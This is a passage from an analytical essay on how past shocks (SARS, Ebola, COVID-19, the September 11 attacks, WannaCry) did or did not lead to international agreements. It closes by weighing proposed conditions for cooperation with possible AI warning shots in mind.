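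SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not tell WHO about it until February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. This broke no rule, because the disease was new and so was not on the list of diseases that governments had to report. Later that month, an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and later advised travellers to avoid several cities, including Toronto, whether or not their governments agreed. In April, China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the concealment of cases. The epidemic was over by July, after about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died. It cost tens of billions of dollars, largely because people had stopped travelling and going out.

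In May 2003, during the epidemic, the Assembly set up a group of governments to finish the revision and told WHO to keep using unofficial reports in the meantime. WHO circulated a complete draft in January 2004, and the Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, 26 months after the global alert. They entered into force in June 2007.

WHO's staff were already putting most of the ideas into practice before SARS, and the shock turned that practice into law, as Chernobyl had done with the nuclear guidelines. The negotiators were also under pressure from a dangerous bird flu that was killing people in Vietnam and Thailand from early 2004. But work on the rules went slowly for eight years before SARS and quickly for the two years after it, which is good evidence that SARS mattered. SARS also made a duty to report seem less burdensome, because it showed that a government could no longer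 keep a large outbreak secret and that trying to do so would damage its reputation.

### What the 2005 Regulations changed

The new Regulations replace the list of three diseases with a test. When national officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they ask four questions:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
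- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a city with a busy international airport would require it under the second and third questions, even before anybody had identified the cause.

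Officials could still answer the questions dishonestly, much as a government could deny that a radioactive release had "radiological safety significance". The drafters therefore let WHO use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and foreign governments. WHO can ask the country concerned to verify a report and expect a first reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

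WHO's director-general can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must consult the affected country and a committee of experts, but neither has a veto. The declaration allows WHO to recommend measures such as screening travellers, but these recommendations are not binding. Governments may go further than WHO advises, though they have to explain why if they significantly disrupt travel or trade. The Regulations also required every country to build up its ability to detect and control outbreaks by 2012, but they do not provide for inspections or penalties.

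### Ebola and the limits of the new rules

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. By June it had spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost a thousand people had died. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal documents showing that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to a mild influenza pandemic in 2009. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

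Governments had neglected their duties too. By 2014, only about a third of them had told WHO that they could detect and control outbreaks as required, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had some of the weakest health systems in the world. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans and other measures that WHO had not called for. These measures punished countries for reporting outbreaks, which the 2005 revision was supposed to prevent.

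WHO responded with a new emergencies programme, a fund for the first weeks of an outbreak, and voluntary outside reviews of national preparedness. Governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccine research. No treaty followed, and the panel's proposal for an intermediate level of alert was not adopted at the time. The response in 2014 had lacked money and compliance, and another agreement promising both would have added little. Nearly all the deaths were also in three poor countries with little power to demand more of the others.

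### COVID-19 and the failure to share vaccines

Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19 to WHO, but many countries tested too few people to count properly. WHO therefore estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. *The Economist* used a similar method and put the total at about 27 million by late 2023, with a wide margin of error.

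The 2005 rules on unofficial reports helped with the first warning. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases that the health authorities in Wuhan had posted online. The next day they asked China to verify it, and China replied on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, but that most governments then did little through February. The Regulations required governments to report outbreaks but required almost nothing of them in response to a warning.

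In April 2020, WHO, CEPI and the vaccine fund Gavi launched what became COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world. Rich and poor countries would order together, spreading the risk across many experimental vaccines. COVAX would then supply countries at the same pace until each had enough for a fifth of its population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX delivered less than half of that by the deadline. Rich governments joined but also placed their own orders with manufacturers, and Canada reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX raised its money later, so its orders were behind theirs in the queue. It depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and when infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government halted exports for most of the year. Many of the doses that rich countries later donated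 arrived close to their expiry date. By the end of 2021, only about one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a dose, while several rich countries were giving third doses. Each government had voters who wanted vaccines first, and COVAX's rules did not stop members from buying elsewhere.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments responded to COVID-19 with amendments to the Regulations and a separate treaty. The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a disease requires rapid international action and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society or trade, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments also create a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations and a mechanism to coordinate funding.

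Because the amendments used the opt-out procedure, they took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. Italy and the United States both rejected them, as 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reported. The American health department's statement, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), objected that they would let WHO "order global lockdowns". WHO's recommendations under the Regulations remain non-binding, so the amendments do not give it that power.

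The pandemic treaty took longer. Some two dozen leaders called for one in March 2021, and the World Health Assembly opened negotiations that December, with a deadline of May 2024. By 2023 the talks were stuck on enforcement, financing and patent ownership, according to Michigan Public's *The world hopes to enact a pandemic treaty by May 2024* (2023). Negotiators missed the deadline, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

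The text (WHO, 2025) requires each party to make national plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, strengthen its health workforce and drug regulators, and report on its progress. Each party must also have a policy on the conditions it attaches when it pays for vaccine and drug research, so that poorer countries get access to the results. Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or if money is available.

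The Agreement's duties are weakest where governments behaved worst during COVID-19. Parties must "consider" setting aside some of the vaccines they buy for countries in need, and "should avoid" unnecessarily large stockpiles. They recognise that emergency trade restrictions ought to be temporary and proportionate, but the Agreement does not forbid governments from blocking vaccine exports. Parties can make reservations, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing. The committee that will review compliance must be "non-punitive".

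The most specific promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it made them. The company would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Companies that did not sign a contract with WHO would have no such obligation. If those that signed made only half of the world's vaccines, the guaranteed donation would be 5% of world output.

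### An agreement nobody can sign

The Agreement left the rules for "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" to an annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get vaccines, drugs and other benefits in return. WHO's members had already adopted a similar exchange in 2011, but only for influenza. They did so after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, having learned that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine Indonesians might not be able to afford.

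Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so as of early December 2026 none has signed or ratified it. Once the annex is adopted, the Agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force, whereas the nuclear notification convention needed the consent of three states. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) warned when the Assembly adopted the Agreement that postponing the hardest issue left the whole treaty in limbo.

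Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. The Assembly gave them until its next annual meeting, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. They met again from 2 to 13 November, and Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The target is now May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

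Developing countries want guarantees before they hand over samples. At the opening of the September round, nearly all the regional groups that spoke called for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African governments have proposed that countries or regions keep the samples and data, and give manufacturers access only after they sign a contract to share benefits. Some governments reply that companies can often find genetic sequences elsewhere. In November, Pakistan's delegate answered that "availability somewhere" was not the same as lawful and traceable access (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

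The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the Agreement, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and the notice period ended a year later. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 153 to three for a non-binding declaration welcoming the Agreement. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) lists the United States, Argentina and Israel as the opponents.

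By May 2026 the American government had made its own agreements with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America, which will share pathogen samples and data in exchange for health funding worth an estimated 20 billion dollars over five years. Moon (2026), in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*, points out that companies might get the data from the United States and so have less reason to accept WHO's terms.

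### Why the larger shock produced less

The comparison with SARS is a little unfair to the COVID-19 negotiators. They adopted a treaty three and a half years after opening talks, while the 2005 Regulations took ten years from the first request. SARS arrived after the groundwork for the Regulations had been done, but in 2020 there was no draft pandemic treaty, and governments were too busy with the emergency to write one. The worst of the pandemic was over by the time the talks were well under way.

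Governments had also already adopted the easier measures. The 2005 Regulations dealt mostly with information, which countries can share without giving up much, and there was no SARS vaccine to argue over. COVID-19 exposed a conflict over who gets scarce medicines, and any rule on that takes something from countries that can afford to buy first. In Fearon's terms, the sides want very different deals, and each year without a deal does less harm now that the pandemic is over. Both make a long delay more likely. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations saw no reason to rush after the September 2026 round. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that spring had not changed the timetable.

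Hostility between the United States and China made matters worse from the beginning. President Trump blamed China for the virus and accused WHO of covering up for it. The UN Security Council, which had called Ebola a threat to peace in 2014, did not agree on a COVID-19 resolution until July 2020, partly because the two governments disagreed over whether to mention WHO. In 2003, by contrast, the Chinese government had admitted its failings and had strong reason to repair its reputation, as the Soviet government had after Chernobyl.

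Lockdowns and vaccine mandates also created domestic opposition to the treaty that the 2005 Regulations never faced. In 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw support for the Agreement and the amendments, calling them "intolerable infringements upon U.S. sovereignty", as quoted by Think Global Health. Negotiators tried to meet this objection with Article 22, which denies WHO any authority to impose lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans, but it did not persuade the critics.

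### An unproven origin and unrestricted research

Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from to the satisfaction of the governments concerned. Many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, where many of the first known cases clustered. Others suspect an accident at one of the city's laboratories, which studied related viruses. A team of international and Chinese scientists called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" in March 2021, but WHO's director-general said all hypotheses needed further study. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied early genetic sequences and information about the laboratories' work. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions.

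The failure to establish what started the pandemic matters much more for rules on laboratory research than for rules on vaccines, which would be useful whatever the cause. Before 2020, some experts already feared that "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more infectious or deadly, might cause a pandemic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people was reason enough to ban the riskiest of it, and that few scientists would have had to change their work. No international ban followed. They add that the subject has become so politicised that limits may now be harder to agree on than before the pandemic.

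The Pandemic Agreement mentions "laboratory biological risk management" twice, once among the subjects for national prevention plans and once among the standards that countries should apply as they build up their laboratories. It prohibits no experiments and gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory, although AI may enable more people to do risky laboratory work.

Their view that a ban would be easy is more doubtful. Many virologists say that some of these experiments help them judge which animal viruses are dangerous, and object that "gain of function" also describes routine work. Limits would also be hard to enforce, because laboratories are small and much of their equipment has ordinary uses. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a plan to add them in 2001. China would have another reason to resist, because accepting new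 limits in response to COVID-19 might look like an admission.

Individual governments have done more. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and a pause in such funding at home until officials wrote a new policy. An earlier American pause followed much smaller events. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but the facts were undisputed, and within months the White House halted funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and a related virus. The pause lasted until December 2017 and applied only to American-funded work.

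## September 11 and WannaCry: agreements after deliberate attacks

Nobody meant to cause the Chernobyl explosion, the collapse of Lehman Brothers or the spread of SARS. Governments want different things from one another when the harm is deliberate. The government responsible for an accident can help the others fix the rules, as the Soviet Union did in 1986, but after an attack the first aim is to stop or punish the attacker. Naming the attacker is also an accusation, which the accused has every reason to deny and the accuser may be unable to prove without revealing secret intelligence.

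On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist network based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. Seventeen days later, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to act against the financing of terrorism. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, and several governments later blamed North Korea. Governments did not adopt any binding rule afterwards on how states may behave in cyberspace.

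### A binding order in three minutes

The Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a decision. On 28 September 2001 it met at 10:50 p.m., unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 and adjourned at 10:53 p.m., according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Diplomats had settled the text in private beforehand.

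States must comply with the parts of the resolution that begin with the Council "decides". They must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and freeze the assets of people who commit or assist in them. They must also deny terrorists a safe haven, control their borders and help with one another's investigations. The parts in which the Council only "calls upon" states to do something, such as join the existing terrorism treaties, are requests. The Council also called on every government to report within 90 days to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members.

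This route is even shorter than the one for health regulations, because no country can opt out. Governments agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions when they join the United Nations, so no parliament had to ratify the resolution. The Council had used this power before, but to deal with particular countries, such as Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. Szasz (2002) observed in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* that the Council was now ordering all states to take specified actions without singling out any one of them.

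Much of the wording of Resolution 1373 was also ready. In December 1999 the UN General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, and the resolution copied its description of the crime almost word for word. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had only four before the attacks. Szasz points out that the United States, which proposed the resolution, had not yet sent the convention to its own Senate. Another 22 countries joined in the next seven months (UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*), and the convention entered into force on 10 April 2002. It now has 191 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

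The September 11 attacks made governments keener to act against terrorism, but did not end their deadlock over another treaty, a comprehensive convention that would define terrorism for all purposes. They have been negotiating it since the 1990s, and a quarter of a century after the attacks they still disagree about whether it should cover the armed forces of states and people fighting a foreign occupation. In its most recent resolution on the subject, the General Assembly recommended another working group to finish the draft (United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*).

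Resolution 1373 avoided the dispute over how to define terrorism by leaving the word undefined. Rosand (2003), in *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism*, explains that the resolution's sponsors wanted it to pass quickly and feared bringing that dispute into the Council.

Agreement was also easier because al-Qaeda had no seat at the United Nations and no government on the Security Council defended it. Several governments also saw an advantage in a campaign against terrorists in general. After the attacks, Russia presented its war in Chechnya as a fight against international terrorism rather than separatism, according to Human Rights Watch (2012).

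Some of the cooperation came from fear of the United States. It began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, after the Taliban government refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Later that month, an Iranian member of parliament warned colleagues that reluctance to carry out UN resolutions on terrorism could have "consequences" for Iran (Washington Institute's *UNSC 1373 and War Against Terror*). Such a threat can lead a government to sign an agreement without changing its estimate of the danger the agreement addresses, because refusing becomes riskier than joining.

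By April 2003 every UN member except São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had sent the committee a report. Rosand notes that even Iraq and North Korea did. But reports are easy to write, and the committee was only then starting to discuss how to check what governments were actually doing. It is also hard to say how much the financial rules hindered terrorists. The official American commission on the attacks estimated that the whole plot had cost between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars, which is easy to hide among ordinary bank transfers.

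### The price of an undefined crime

Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so each government could decide whom to treat as a terrorist. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the eleven years after the September 11 attacks. Many of the new laws allowed longer detention without charge, searches without a judge's approval, or special courts. The resolution mentioned human rights only in connection with refugees, and officials often cited it to justify abusive laws. In 2009 Navanethem Pillay, the UN's human rights chief, said the resolution had "a very serious negative impact on human rights".

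A Turkish court sentenced two students to more than eight years in prison for taking part in peaceful protests, including one where they unfurled a banner demanding free education. In 2012, an Ethiopian court convicted three journalists and two opposition politicians of terrorism offences, based largely on online articles and phone calls about peaceful protests.

Some of this would have happened anyway. At least 51 countries already had counterterrorism laws, and governments that want to jail their critics can usually find a law to charge them under. Human Rights Watch also includes the British police's searches of more than half a million people without reasonable suspicion between 2007 and 2011, but the police used a power from an act of 2000, before the attacks. The similarity of the new laws is stronger evidence that the Council had an effect. Scheppele (2010) found very similar laws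 in countries as different as Canada, China and Vanuatu, which had no common enemy.

The Council also expanded a blacklist it had started in 1999 for people linked to the Taliban and later extended to al-Qaeda. States had to freeze the assets of everyone on it. The Council often listed people on the basis of secret information, and at first had no procedure for removing them. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added in October 2001. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on his assets because he had been given no chance to see or answer the evidence. The Council created an ombudsman in 2009, and Kadi came off the list in 2012.

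From 2003 the Council told states that their measures had to comply with human rights law, but it left Resolution 1373 in place. In 2010 Martin Scheinin, the United Nations expert on human rights and counterterrorism, urged it to replace the resolution before its tenth anniversary. His successors have found similar abuses. By 2019, 66% of the relevant complaints the office had sent to governments concerned security measures used against civil society, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds interactive dialogue* (2019). In March 2026 Ben Saul, who now holds the post, again called for an international definition of terrorism (The Express Tribune, 2026).

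The Council could act quickly partly because it consulted so few governments, and it has kept the power to legislate. In 2004 it ordered states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. According to McKeever (2021), *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism*, it issued far more counterterrorism law after the rise of the Islamic State group in 2014 than it had after September 11. McKeever doubts that much of this law was necessary or effective, and thinks the Council should make law this way only in exceptional cases.

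### From September 11 to Iraq

The attacks also helped the American government win support for a war against Iraq, which had not carried them out. In January 1998, a group of foreign policy specialists that included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz had urged President Bill Clinton in a letter to remove the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein. That October, Congress passed a law that made his removal an aim of American policy, but there was little support for an invasion.

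By September 2001 Rumsfeld was secretary of defence and Wolfowitz was his deputy. According to the commission's report (2004), Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq when President George W. Bush met his advisers at Camp David the weekend after the attacks. Bush decided to deal with Afghanistan first. Over the following year, his administration argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones, and might pass them to terrorists. Congress authorised force in October 2002. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks. The commission found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in carrying them out.

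The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of the weapons. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed.

Defenders of the invasion of Iraq replied that September 11 had changed how much risk a president could accept, whoever was behind the attacks. This argument is reasonable in principle, and governments drew a similar lesson from Chernobyl about reactors that had nothing to do with the accident. But Chernobyl gave them new information about reactors. The September 11 attacks made Americans more afraid of Iraq's weapons without adding any evidence about them.

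In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq as a precedent for a harsh response against something that did not cause the shock. They write that officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks as an excuse. The financing convention and the plan to remove Saddam Hussein both existed before the attacks, which made them politically possible. A shock strengthens whichever plan is ready, even one aimed at the wrong target.

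September 11 built more support for invading Iraq in Washington than at the United Nations. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to disarm, but France, Russia and others would not authorise an invasion, and the United States gave up seeking a vote. Eighteen months after September 11, the sympathy that had helped pass Resolution 1373 was not enough to win support for a war that several members thought unjustified.

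### WannaCry and the hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and spread from one Windows computer to another without anyone having to open a file. It used a flaw that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had discovered and kept secret for its own use. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

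The WannaCry attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a web address nobody owned. He registered the address, which turned out to act as an off switch, and most of the spread stopped.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst hit, though the attackers had not singled it out. The attack disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and infected 595 family doctors' practices (HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*). Some trusts had shut down their own systems as a precaution. About 19,000 appointments were cancelled in a week, according to the ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency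 care. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost at 92 million pounds for the NHS and around 8 billion dollars worldwide.

The National Audit Office found that the health department had received a warning about such attacks a year earlier. The NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so it was unclear at first who should lead the response (Digital Health News' *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*).

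Security companies noticed within days that parts of WannaCry's code resembled earlier North Korean programs. The United States did not formally accuse North Korea until December 2017, seven months after the attack. Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand supported the accusation, and North Korea denied it. After September 11, by contrast, American officials suspected al-Qaeda within hours. Investigators may take similarly long to identify who is behind an AI-enabled cyberattack, and by then public attention will probably have moved on.

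### Accusations without binding rules

The United Nations already had a forum for writing rules when WannaCry struck. In 2015 a group of government experts there had agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including that they should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. A new group of experts from 25 countries was trying to go further, but its talks broke down the month after the attack.

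The experts could not agree on how a state may respond to a cyberattack. The United States and its allies wanted the group to confirm that the laws on self-defence and lesser forms of retaliation applied in cyberspace. Cuba publicly objected that this would help to justify military action, and Russia and China reportedly opposed it too. The argument was older than WannaCry, so the attack probably did not cause the breakdown, but it did not prevent it either. It may have sharpened the dispute, since a real attack with a suspected state behind it gives the right to retaliate more practical importance.

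An even more expensive attack, NotPetya, began on 27 June 2017. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did roughly 10 billion dollars of damage. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. If the accusation was correct, Russia, one of the governments negotiating the rules, broke existing norms within days of the talks' collapse.

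Since then, governments have made joint accusations much more often. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018, and the European Union included a North Korean company in its first sanctions for cyberattacks in 2020. These measures mean slightly greater consequences for the people named, but they have not stopped North Korea. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

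The UN talks resumed in two rival forums, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. In 2021 both reaffirmed the norms of 2015, and in 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent forum. The norms remain voluntary. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a binding treaty on cybercrime, but it deals with criminals and police cooperation and does not regulate states' own cyber operations.

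Wilkinson and colleagues argue that WannaCry strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. The case for the first claim is good, at least in Britain. The government centralised its response to cyber crises, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months before the attack, gained authority by handling it well.

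Their claim about norms is weaker. They write in a footnote that WannaCry "resulted in" the UN norms, but they also date the norms to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may have made the norm on infrastructure more vivid, but hospitals also came under attack during the COVID-19 pandemic, just before governments reaffirmed that norm in 2021. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that WannaCry produced "minimal international governance", and blame the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That can only be part of the explanation, because the UN experts were meeting at the time and already had a set of norms to build on.

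The bigger obstacle was that a binding rule would have restricted the governments writing it. Resolution 1373 targeted private groups, and the Council's members gave up almost nothing by adopting it. A treaty on cyberattacks would have limited the intelligence agencies and armed forces of the United States, Russia and China, all of which break into foreign computers. It would also have been hard to enforce, because a state can hide its part in an attack for months or deny it indefinitely.

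Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for such a treaty in February 2017, before WannaCry. He proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from attacks by states. Two days after WannaCry appeared, he wrote that governments should stop hoarding software flaws and report them to the companies that could fix them. In November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose, which still allowed it to keep some secret. No government took up the treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other technology companies signed their own voluntary accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses.

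## What separates the shocks that led to agreements from those that did not

September 11 and WannaCry differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, so the table below adds the other main cases. The agreement lag is the time from the shock to the adoption of the best-known agreement credited to it. For the missile crisis, the lag starts at the end of the crisis, and for epidemics, at the World Health Organization's alert or emergency declaration. The loss figure for 2008, a fall of more than 2 trillion dollars in asset values, comes from Wilkinson and colleagues.

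| Shock | Deaths or losses | Harm crossed borders | Cause agreed | Existing forum | Text ready | Agreement and lag | Binding | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Very few deaths | Threatened to | Yes | Geneva disarmament committee | Yes | Hotline, 8 months; test ban, 9 months | Yes | Underground tests |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No measurable harm to health | No | Yes | IAEA | Model agreements | None | n/a | n/a |
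| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; later toll disputed | Yes | Source yes, reactor design no | IAEA | Yes | Notification and assistance conventions, 5 months | Yes | Reactor safety, compensation |
| September 11, 2001 | Almost 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Security Council | Yes | Resolution 1373, 17 days | Yes | A definition of terrorism |
| SARS, 2003 | 774 deaths | Yes | Yes | WHO | In part | Health Regulations, 26 months | Yes | Inspections, penalties |
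| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Over $2 trillion | Yes | Broadly | Basel Committee | In part | Basel III, 27 months | Through national law | Lenders outside banking |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Over 150,000 people displaced | Very slightly | Yes | IAEA | No | Vienna Declaration, 47 months | No | Compulsory upgrades to old plants |
| Ebola, 2014 | Over 11,300 deaths | Yes | Yes | WHO | Rules already in force | None | n/a | n/a |
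| WannaCry, 2017 | About $8 billion | Yes | No | UN expert group | Voluntary norms | None | n/a | n/a |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years | Yes | No | WHO | No | Pandemic Agreement, 64 months | Not yet in force | Firm duties to share vaccines |

The lag depends on which agreement counts as the response. For Chernobyl, it is 5 months to the two conventions but 98 to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the first treaty aimed at preventing another explosion. For COVID-19, it is 52 months to the amended Health Regulations, which already bind most countries, and 64 to the Pandemic Agreement, which does not yet bind any country.

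Adoption can also come long before any change in behaviour. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, noted that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to work out what caused a crisis and then to write and apply the rules. Balleisen gave Basel III as an example, and American regulators are still due to vote on its last part this month.

### The size of the harm

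In this table, the size of the harm is a poor guide to whether governments agreed or how quickly. The hotline followed a crisis that killed hardly anyone. COVID-19 killed at least 19,000 times as many people as SARS, but the agreement that followed it took about two and a half times as long as the one after SARS.

Ten famous cases cannot prove much, but a larger study of political attention found something similar. *Upsetting the agenda* (Alexandrova, 2015) examined 4,725 events outside the European Union between 1975 and 2012 that might have caught its leaders' attention: disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks with at least 100 dead or injured, and armed conflicts, counted year by year. According to the published conclusions of the European Council, where the national leaders meet, the leaders discussed 97 of these events, about 2%. They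 discussed 7% of the conflicts and attacks but only about 0.5% of the disasters.

The death toll had some effect on whether leaders discussed an event. Among conflicts and attacks, each additional thousand deaths raised the odds of a discussion by about 4%. Happening in a country neighbouring Europe multiplied the odds by about seven, the same effect as roughly 48,000 additional deaths. For disasters, each additional thousand deaths raised the odds by less than 1%. Once an event was on the agenda, the death toll had no significant effect on how much of the leaders' text it took up.

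Events also competed for the leaders' attention. The earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people, but the leaders did not discuss it at their next meeting, which was about Greece's debts. Alexandrova found that leaders were less likely to discuss an event if it happened in a year with many others or in a country where such events were common.

This is only indirect evidence about agreements, because a mention at a summit is much less than a treaty. Some specialists give size more weight. Balleisen lists the severity of the harm among the factors that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform, and Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, counts damage and deaths among the causes of attention. Both also list other influences, such as how an event is explained and who mobilises around it. Balleisen adds "proximity", the extent to which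 people think a crisis has implications for them. A distant accident can seem close if it involves a familiar kind of machine.

The signing threshold may explain why the death toll is such a poor guide to whether a shock leads to an agreement. A government deciding whether to sign has to consider how much harm it expects in future and how much of that harm the agreement would prevent. A large past loss may not change either estimate by much. For example, many citizens thought of the pandemic as finished by the time their governments were negotiating over vaccines.

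### Two lists of conditions

Two recent analyses, both written with AI in mind, propose what is needed besides a large shock to produce cooperation. The newsletter comparing historical warning shots with possible ones from AI names five conditions: an institution that can bring states together and draft a treaty, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and an available solution. Wilkinson and colleagues name four: people see the event as a shared crisis, somebody has the authority to act and is accepted as legitimate, there are established routes for turning decisions into action, and the main players' incentives are sufficiently aligned.

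A useful condition has to be present in the successes and missing from at least some of the failures. It should also be checkable before anyone knows the outcome.

Having an existing institution does not distinguish the shocks that led to agreements from those that did not. Every shock in the table had a forum available, including the three that led to no agreement. Institutions still matter because they take years to build, but the shocks differed much more in their institutions' procedures than in whether an institution existed. The Security Council could bind every country by a vote of its own members, while the Pandemic Agreement needs dozens of ratifications and cannot yet receive any.

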